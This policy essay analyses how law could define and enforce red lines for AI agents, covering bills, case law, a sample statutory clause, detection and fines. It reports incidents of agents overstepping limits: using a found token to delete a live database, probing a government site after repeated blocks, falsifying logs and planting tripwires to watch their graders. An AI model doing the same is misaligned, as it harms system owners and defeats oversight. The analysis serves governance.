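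The second definition is closer to the danger that worries people, but no one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. "Undermining" is also weaker than "overthrowing", and an opponent of the bill could ask whether it covers a system that writes persuasive propaganda.

The first definition usefully includes systems that "can easily be modified" to have the forbidden capabilities. Without that phrase, a developer could keep a model just below the line and let customers add the missing capabilities with a better harness.

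The sponsors also want a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. MeriTalk describes systems with those capabilities as prohibited outright, but the sponsors' summary says the capabilities should be removed and doesn't class them as superintelligence. A company whose model can already attack computers would have to destroy it under MeriTalk's reading, but only alter it under the summary. The sponsors also propose pausing all advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place, which would effectively freeze AI at its current level.

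If a law bans an ability, someone has to measure whether a system has it. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give that job to the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to a committee in September 2025. SB 53 and the European code instead leave companies to define their own capability thresholds.

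The FRONTIER Act could also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model for something it is able to do, before anyone uses that ability, depending on how courts read one definition. The act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Those adjectives describe the risk, which is itself only a material chance of harm. A model that creates such a chance today arguably presents a "present" risk, even if any attack is years away. Lawyers normally call a harm imminent when it is about to happen, so a developer would reply that the word must add something to the definition and that the government has to show that disaster is near. Congress could avoid years of litigation by choosing between the two meanings now.

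Ability is the earliest of the possible triggers, but it is a poor way to catch misconduct by weaker systems. A ban on superintelligence would not cover an agent of ordinary ability that steals a password. It would also forbid a highly capable system that never misbehaves. The ban's supporters intend this, because they doubt that anyone can verify good behaviour in advance.

### Defining the line by size of developer

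Definitions based on model size determine which companies a law binds. In SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, these definitions all start with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, and the threshold spares small companies from writing reports about harmless software, but it is a weak indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous.

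Revenue and spending thresholds leave out different developers. New York originally defined large developers as those that had spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law uses annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A laboratory that spent that much on computing but had no product would have been a large developer under the old test but not under the new one.

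The Kill Switch Act has the narrowest coverage. It applies to systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop at market prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model launched in January would therefore fail the revenue test that year. An unreleased model has no customers, so on a strict reading the bill would miss the research model behind most of the July attack. The bill also exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

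The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that officials would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text does not expressly let them change its list of incidents.

The FRONTIER Act is better on this point. Its emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and to a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Its heavier duties depend on both a company's revenue and its AI spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.

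However, officials could only raise these thresholds, which is a mistake if dangerous abilities come to require less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and the law would not cover its developer at all. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the size definitions.

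Size limits make sense for duties that are expensive to meet, such as annual audits, but much less sense for a ban on conduct. A company whose server an agent has broken into suffers the same damage whether the agent's model cost $1 million or $1 billion to train, and ordinary hacking laws contain no size exemption. If Congress ever forbids agents to take access they were not given, it should apply that rule to every developer and operator, and keep size limits only for the expensive duties.

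## Hard cases for a legal definition

Anyone who writes a ban on agents' conduct has to describe acts that nobody has seen yet. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, illustrated this difficulty with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but less clearly a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought every rule has a penumbra, because people keep inventing things that resemble the standard case in some ways and differ from it in others. The word "vehicle" does not settle the doubtful cases, so someone has to decide them.

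A rule against agents copying themselves also has borderline cases. It clearly covers an agent that installs itself on a stranger's server, but it may not cover an agent that starts a different company's model, hands over its notes and lets that model finish the job.

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning is secure. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would stop a group of patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but the ban was presumably not meant to keep out memorials, so Fuller thought a judge must know what a rule is for before applying it. The equivalent case for agents is a safety researcher who has an agent copy itself between two machines in a sealed laboratory to test whether it can.

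Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines and was convicted under a law covering stolen motor vehicles. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law's wording suggested things that travel on land, and people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. A developer could use the same defence if it was unclear whether a criminal ban covered what its agent did.

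### Rules and standards for agents

Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses water pollution to illustrate the difference between a rule and a standard. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and lets a court decide later which substances count.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on agents costs $5 million to write and $10 each time someone checks an action against it, while a one-line standard costs $500,000 to write and $1,000 in lawyers' time per check. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 4,500 checks. A large developer's agents probably take that many actions every second, which is a strong reason to prefer rules for anything agents do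 often.

A detailed rule also does not have to burden everyone. Kaplow describes complex regulations on which roads trucks carrying hazardous cargo may use. Most drivers never carry such cargo and can ignore the regulations, while the few who do have good reason to learn them. Similarly, a furniture maker that uses one agent for invoices would not have to learn every detail if the developers built the rule into their products.

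A precise rule will prohibit harmless acts and fail to cover harmful ones. For example, "An AI agent may not start a copy of itself" would stop a user from having five copies of an agent share a long spreadsheet job, but it would not stop an agent from installing a different model on a stolen server. Legislators can add exceptions and further prohibitions only for the cases they foresee.

The rule "An AI agent may not act dangerously" would be too vague. It could cover almost any harmful act, but a developer could not test a product against it and might learn what it meant only from a verdict. American courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions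 for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical instance of each crime and guess how risky it was.

Some vague phrases can still survive a legal challenge. The court in *Johnson* accepted that juries may judge whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulations than in criminal laws. "No meaningful human oversight" is therefore fairly safe in California's SB 53, where it helps determine what companies must report, but it would be much more vulnerable as the definition of a crime.

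Kaplow adds that rules and standards differ in degree. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study to decide which substances are hazardous, the standard works almost like a rule. An official guide to what counts as meaningful oversight of agents could have the same effect on that standard, for example by requiring reviewers to catch a stated share of planted errors.

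### Six cases and three formulas

Three formulations from existing laws and bills could define what a red line forbids. The first is conduct without meaningful human oversight, used here without California's added requirements about crime and scale. The second is sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and the third is acting outside granted authorisation. The table applies each formulation to six invented cases.

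| Case | No meaningful human oversight | Sabotage of a shutdown instruction | Outside granted authorisation | Should a ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts copies of itself to share a workload, as its operator allows | Possibly, if nobody watches the copies | No | No | No |
| An agent finds a password and uses it to finish its task | Yes, unless a person was checking its steps | No | Yes, unless its instructions were very broad | Yes |
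| An agent keeps running because a network fault blocked the stop command | Arguably, while the fault lasts | Only on a loose reading | Depends on when its permission ended | No, but its operator should have planned for a fault |
| An agent hired to test a client's security strays onto a third party's server | No, if a person was watching closely | No | Yes, if the server owner's consent is what counts | Yes |
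| A person approves a research agent's training runs in bulk | Depends on "meaningful" | No | No | Disputed |
| A thousand agents each keep within their permissions and together do what none was allowed to do | Yes, if nobody watches the whole group | No | Not if a court looks at one agent at a time | Yes |

The shutdown formula rarely covers anything harmless, but it misses most of the harm. The one harmless case it might cover is a network fault. The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, lists "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system, without specifying who or what must do the interfering. A broken cable interferes with an instruction in the ordinary sense of the word. The bill's item on concealment includes the words "by such technology", so a lawyer could argue that their omission from the shutdown item was deliberate. Adding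 them to that item would remove the doubt.

The oversight formula covers more cases but often gives the wrong answer. Under it, the harmless copies might count as a violation because nobody is watching them. The security tester's actions would not count as one if an engineer followed every step, even though the engineer also failed to notice that the server belonged to someone else.

Bulk approval is harder to judge. A researcher who approves 300 training runs at ten seconds each has probably examined none of them. Another researcher might spend a day setting limits that apply to all 300 runs, then approve them with one click. The second researcher has exercised more control with fewer clicks, so a court could not decide the case by counting approvals. People also disagree about whether the law should restrict bulk-approved training runs at all, depending on how much they fear AI that improves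 its successors.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the password case. In April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found an access token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The authorisation formula fits this case well, as long as permission to read a file does not imply permission to use any token inside it. The formula would fit less well if an operator had told the agent to "fix whatever is wrong".

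The security tester case is hard because it is unclear whose authorisation counts. The Kill Switch Act refers to authorisation by the system's developer or operator. If the client put the wrong address on its list, the tester did what its operator had authorised, even though the server's owner never gave permission. The bill's testing exemption might also apply. The bill defines "red-teaming" as a search for flaws in an AI system in a controlled environment, which does not describe an attack on a client's network, but it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

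A definition that covers only what "an agent" does can miss violations that many agents commit together. Suppose a thousand agents may each download 200 customer records a day. Together they can copy a database of 200,000 records in one day, and no individual log would show a violation. Something similar may have happened to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which had to pause new sign-ups in May 2026 during an attack involving hundreds of packages. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and that OpenAI was investigating. Anyone may publish a package on RubyGems, and the trouble came partly from the number of packages. Unlike the agents in the example, those agents also tried to steal access keys, which none of them could have had permission to do.

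The authorisation formula gives the most sensible answers overall, but it needs a definition of who can grant permission and a way to count a group's actions together.

### Intention

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. Someone who takes another diner's coat by mistake is not a thief. Likewise, American hacking law punishes unauthorised access to a computer only if it is intentional.

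When an agent breaks into a computer system, prosecutors may find that nobody intended it. Some legal experts expect any criminal investigation of the summer's attacks to face an extremely high burden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create such models intending to commit a crime. By that test, the Hugging Face attack would probably lead to no charges, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

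It is doubtful whether the agents themselves had knowledge or intent. One of the July agents wrote that its user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. If a human hacker had written that, a prosecutor would use it as evidence that the hacker knew the limits of the authorisation. But language models learn to produce such text from human writing, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects anything like knowledge or intent. Courts also have no obvious way to punish a program.

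In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention might let a company escape liability by giving a job to an agent instead of an employee. They propose to avoid the question of intention by holding the people and companies that make and use agents to objective standards, which are based on how the defendant behaved and not on what anyone had in mind.

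In the PocketOS case, a court applying such a standard would ask whether a reasonably careful company leaves a powerful token where an agent can read it, and whether a careful developer would have tested for this behaviour. It would not need to establish the agent's intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger's owner, who doesn't intend an attack but knows one could happen and is responsible if the cage is left unlocked.

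Under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, companies that build or run agents could face criminal as well as civil liability when those agents hack something. Participants at a panel reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also noted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Recklessness would suit the worst cases better than presuming intent or imposing no criminal liability, because prosecutors could prove it from a company's own test results and warnings.

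One objection to Ayres and Balkin's approach is that it needs a person or company to hold to the standard. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has dealt with non-human entities such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. Someone might download an open-weight model that several strangers have modified, start it on a rented server and disappear. The objection is serious in such cases, but it has little force for the breaches that companies disclosed in 2026, each of which led back to a large company that could be held to the standard.

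Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies of their own, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Responsibility would stay with people or institutions. This approach could help when a statute requires intent. But both sides could call expert witnesses on each factor, so objective standards would probably be cheaper to apply.

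### Agents that follow the law

Ayres and Balkin's proposal mostly applies after something has gone wrong. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law. They focus on agents that can do computer work as well as a human expert, and could therefore commit most of the crimes a person can commit with a computer. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them a legal person's rights, so an agent could break a legal duty even if no human had intended the act.

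An agent designed this way would treat the law as a limit on its instructions. If the furniture maker told it to pay an invoice and it could do so only by using the accountant's password without permission, it would leave the invoice unpaid and explain why. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, limits the proposal to a defined set of rules, so agents would not have to obey every law. In the discussion below it, the author bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their objectives. One reader objected that an AI that follows people's preferences would already obey any law that is obviously good. That objection is weak when agents serve millions of users, since one user may want to rob another.

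In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal part of the proposal, finding that some legal systems, including Spain's, already recognise entities that bear duties without being full legal persons. She doubts the technical part because an agent may comply during testing and stop when supervision weakens.

The July attack supports her doubt. Many of the agents involved recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway, so teaching them more law would probably not have stopped them. Law-following design is still worth pursuing as a safeguard, but a statute can't depend on it working. The design also requires a clear law. An agent that must decide for itself whether its supervision is "meaningful" has a strong incentive to answer yes, particularly if training has rewarded it for finishing tasks.

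### Authorisation after *Van Buren*

Authorisation looks easier to establish than intention. American law already has a test for it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer to look up a licence plate for about $5,000. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who may open a database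 does not commit this offence by opening it for a bad reason.

The majority worried that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals, including employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy. That is a good reason to keep the test narrow for people, but that test works poorly for agents.

People mostly limit the purposes for which an agent may use its access, rather than the access itself. A user who connects an agent to her email to book a trip gives it access to the whole mailbox. If the agent then reads her medical correspondence and passes it to an insurer, it misuses access that it was given. Under Van Buren v. United States, such misuse does not count as exceeding authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though other laws may apply.

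An agent can also open gates itself. The token at PocketOS gave anyone who presented it access to the cloud account, so the software treated the agent as authorised. *Van Buren* left open whether contracts and written policies count as gates, or only technical barriers. If only technical barriers count, the agent's operator could argue that a working credential proves authorisation. Courts have usually been stricter about borrowed and stolen passwords, but a new statute should settle the point explicitly.

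Finally, two parties may each have a say over whether an agent can enter a system. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company could no longer rely on users' permission to collect their Facebook data once Facebook had told it to stop. A shopping agent raises the same problem when its user wants it to enter a shop's website and the shop does not. Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill, would give agents secure access to certain large platforms and require the agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

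In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered how the hacking law applies to AI agents. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the ruling means that an agent can't violate that law but its user might. On that view, the agent's conduct matters only as evidence against a person, and a prosecutor still has to find someone who intended the access.

### A sample clause

The following draft builds on a ban on self-granted access. Its rule specifies the forbidden acts in advance, and people's state of mind affects only the punishment.

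1. An AI agent may use an account, credential, computer or network connection only if a person entitled to grant that access has recorded the grant beforehand. The record must name the system, the permitted acts and any limits.
2. The fact that a credential works is not a grant, and neither is another AI agent's approval.
3. Pages and services open to the public need no record unless their owner has barred AI agents.
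4. Agents that one operator runs for a common purpose, including copies, count as one agent. Every limit applies to their combined acts.
5. An AI agent may not prevent or delay an instruction to stop. It must stop by itself after ten minutes without contact with its operator.
6. An operator may test whether an agent would break rule 5 if it has recorded the test beforehand and the agent is on an isolated system. This exemption ends if the agent gets out.
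7. Any breach of rules 1 to 5 is a crossing, whatever anyone intended, and the operator must immediately stop every agent involved.
8. A person commits a crime only by intending a crossing or by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of one.

The harmless copies comply with this clause if they run on machines the operator has recorded. The agent that uses a password it found violates the clause. The agent affected by the network fault does not cross the line if it stops after ten minutes, and the operator must build in that timer. The security tester crosses the line because the client had no right to grant access to someone else's server. Its operator has to stop it but commits no crime if the mistake was honest. The thousand agents cross the line once their combined downloads exceed the recorded limit.

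Approving training runs in bulk remains legal. Legislators who worry about self-improvement would therefore need a separate rule that does not depend on how carefully anyone reviews the runs, such as a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research.

The clause would also have covered the July attack regardless of the agents' motives, because Hugging Face had granted no permission. It needs no general exemption for security tests, since a company can record a grant for its own test machines.

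Several terms in the definition still call for judgement. If the client rents its server from a hosting company, both may have some claim to be "entitled to grant" access. A company's sales agent and its invoice agent may or may not have a "common purpose". An agent that takes five seconds to save a file before stopping has technically delayed an instruction. If an operator wrote a record so broad that it permitted nearly everything, a court would have to decide whether it really named the permitted acts. Juries would have to decide which risks were unreasonable, as they already do in other criminal cases. Most of these questions concern documents and events that a court can examine, so they are easier to settle than the question of whether oversight was meaningful.

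Rule 4 applies only to agents with the same operator. If a thousand families' AI travel agents crash an airline's website while looking for the same cheap fare, nobody has broken the rule. A crowd of human customers can do the same, and the airline has to handle both by limiting traffic.

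## Detecting a crossing and enforcing the limit

A ban on agents taking access for themselves works only if someone notices a violation, finds out whose agent it was, stops it and penalizes the operator. In 2026, noticing the violation and identifying the operator took between a week and several months.

### How long notice took

Hugging Face itself noticed the July attack and shut the agents out a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that messages between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but that the company understood their significance only after a security alert in July.

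In a case in Australia, the victim noticed nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent running inside the company, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

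The site had a flaw that let anyone send instructions to its server through the public query page, without an account or password. The agent used the flaw to list files, read parts of the site's code and settings, and create a small test file. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the system had repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for a way around, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The site held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

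| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
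| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI apparently took 54 days to learn what its agent had done. It then waited another 29 days to tell the victim. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have given notice much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

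The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and the staff then spent several days confirming the flaw before the news reached the prime minister's office.

### Searching the logs

An operator can search its agents' activity logs for violations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of test and training runs, and found the Medicare breach. By October, the company was using about 7,000 processors to search around 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

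Real breaches are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms in a billion runs, and investigators would have to find perhaps a hundred real breaches among them. A smaller developer might not be able to afford the search.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence. The July agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. War on the Rocks reports that some of them also planted hidden tripwires to observe whatever was grading them and pass the results to the others. A law that relies on logs should therefore require operators to store them on machines that the agents cannot write to. The victim's logs are a useful second record because an agent would have to falsify both sets in the same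 way.

### What a reporting deadline can fix

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days. Each period starts only when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to suspect it.

In the Medicare case, a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A 72-hour deadline would have expired almost four weeks before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI was unaware of the breach. A reporting law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents, because otherwise a developer can postpone its deadline by not looking for breaches.

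The American laws probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach anyway, because it injured nobody and happened during a test. They also require reports to the government, but the system's owner needs the warning first, because the flaw may still be open. A better rule would require the developer to notify that owner within three days, even if the facts are incomplete, through a contact monitored around the clock. Australia is considering mandatory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a reporting duty.

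The US government has so far focused on encouraging incident reporting. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. The administration has not announced any mandatory rules, though it may face more pressure once Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

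Companies hesitate to report an attack partly because the report could be used against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, but it was due to lapse in early December. Renewing it would help in cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim knows about the attack, but would do little in cases like Medicare's, where only the developer had the information.

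### Whose agent was it?

A victim that detects an attack still has to find out who is responsible. Representative Josh Gottheimer compares his Stop Rogue AI Act to the rule that cars must carry licence plates, so that a person hit by one can find the driver (IANS). *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) similarly proposes combining identifiers for agents with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

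An identifier could work like the certificates that websites already use. The developer would issue each agent a digital certificate, and the agent would use it to sign its requests. An online shop or government website could check the signature, look up the responsible company and block that agent if it misbehaved.

An agent without a certificate that identifies it can look like an ordinary visitor to a website. Websites could refuse all unsigned traffic, but they would then need another way to recognise people, who might have to prove their identity just to read a page. Identifiers are therefore most useful for holding well-behaved agents to a site's rules.

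Investigators can start tracing an agent that hides from the internet address behind each connection, which usually belongs to a company that rents out computers. A law could require developers and cloud companies to record which agent run made each outside connection, and to answer a victim's enquiry within hours. Under such a law, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI in a day. Tracing would be slower if the agents worked through hijacked machines, because investigators would have to trace each machine in turn.

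Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that when an incident is traced to a company, its leaders should answer for it. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents".

### Outside auditors and licences

A developer that searches its own logs may be tempted to interpret them favorably. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both provide for outside auditors. Researchers from METR and Redwood played a similar role after the July attack, but War on the Rocks objects that they began work only after OpenAI had detected and described the incident.

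Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company all year, could check for red-line crossings without waiting for an incident. American bank regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, even though dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank. Embedding evaluators does not help much unless they can see the right records and have the power to stop what they find.

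It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution. A law on AI audits could copy all three changes.

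The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Trump and the heads of six technology companies, also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. It may improve companies' habits, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor who finds a violation has to rely on the company to act. The accord could have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive customers about their practices. But the commission would be punishing only the misleading statement, and only after someone had discovered it.

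Under licensing, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, much as an aircraft maker does before selling a plane. But the Medicare agent and most of the July agents were internal, so a licence that applied only to release would have missed them. The licence would also have to cover internal use with access to tools.

A regulator may also depend on the company it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Regulators did not fully understand one of the aircraft's flight-control systems, which pushed the nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, since most of the expertise is inside the companies.

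### How a shutdown order would run

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would have to find that a covered incident had occurred before issuing an emergency order. The secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The U.S. House text lets the secretary order a company to suspend particular accounts, cut off users, stop the model from running or shut it down.

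The bill also asks officials to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. These would matter if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, because shutting it down abruptly could do harm.

The company would carry out the order, because the government would have no way to shut down the system directly. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this through an audit, the system's operating data or an on-site inspection.

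The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, since the July attack lasted only about two days. But a mistaken order could keep a product offline for weeks while judges considered it.

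The bill has a gap at each end of this process. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, not on credible evidence that one is about to happen. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a company must pass to restart its model. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 without a published standard.

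A shutdown order cannot stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer controls only its own servers. Officials could approach the cloud companies that run the copies, but many of these companies would fall below the bill's revenue threshold. An order could work for advanced "closed-weight" models. These were the main concern of the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, who said they were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026)).

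Even a hosted model can cause harm before an official reads the first report. The developer's own monitoring therefore has to stop an agent within minutes, and a government order is more useful for keeping the company from restarting it too soon.

### Would the fines deter anyone?

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this view, a fine *F* imposed with probability *p* deters a company only if *p* × *F* is greater than the gain.

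Among the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act has the largest fines for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a company has $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day. Its maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion. It could release a model a month early by skipping a legally required safety assessment. The release would be public, but regulators might not discover the missing assessment.

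| Extra revenue during the month | Gain from releasing early | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | 27% |
| 20% | $600 million | 55% |
| 40% | $1.2 billion | Even certainty would not be enough |

The table overstates the gain somewhat because it counts revenue without subtracting the cost of running the model. But it also leaves out customers who might stay with whichever company is first, which would increase the gain. Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the chance of being penalized would have to be higher than the table shows to deter a company.

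If regulators caught one such offence in four, deterring the company in the middle row would take a fine of $2.4 billion, or 6.6% of its annual revenue. The AI Act already allows fines of 7% for the practices it bans. Legislators who add a red line for agents should use at least 7%.

A forced delay may work better than a larger fine. If a company gains a month by cheating and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, delaying its next release by more than four months would remove the expected gain, and regulators would not have to estimate how much the month was worth. The delay would also hurt the company's customers, which is a reason to reserve this penalty for deliberate violations.

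State fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, an amount the company in the example earns in about 14 minutes. New York will allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that would lose $100 million a day in revenue by obeying such an order would be better off paying the fine. But the bill also lets the attorney general go to court, and managers who ignore a judge's order risk punishment for contempt, which is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

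The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Enforcement will probably be slow, as the Commission investigated X for about two years before issuing its first fine under a comparable law on online platforms, in December 2025.

Heavy fines can also discourage disclosure. OpenAI revealed the Medicare breach itself, but its lawyers might have advised against this if it had meant a fine of 11 days' revenue. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem by counting voluntary disclosure in a company's favour. A clearer rule would set a low fine for a breach that a company reports on time and a very high one for a breach that it hides.

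### Would a country that stops alone lose?

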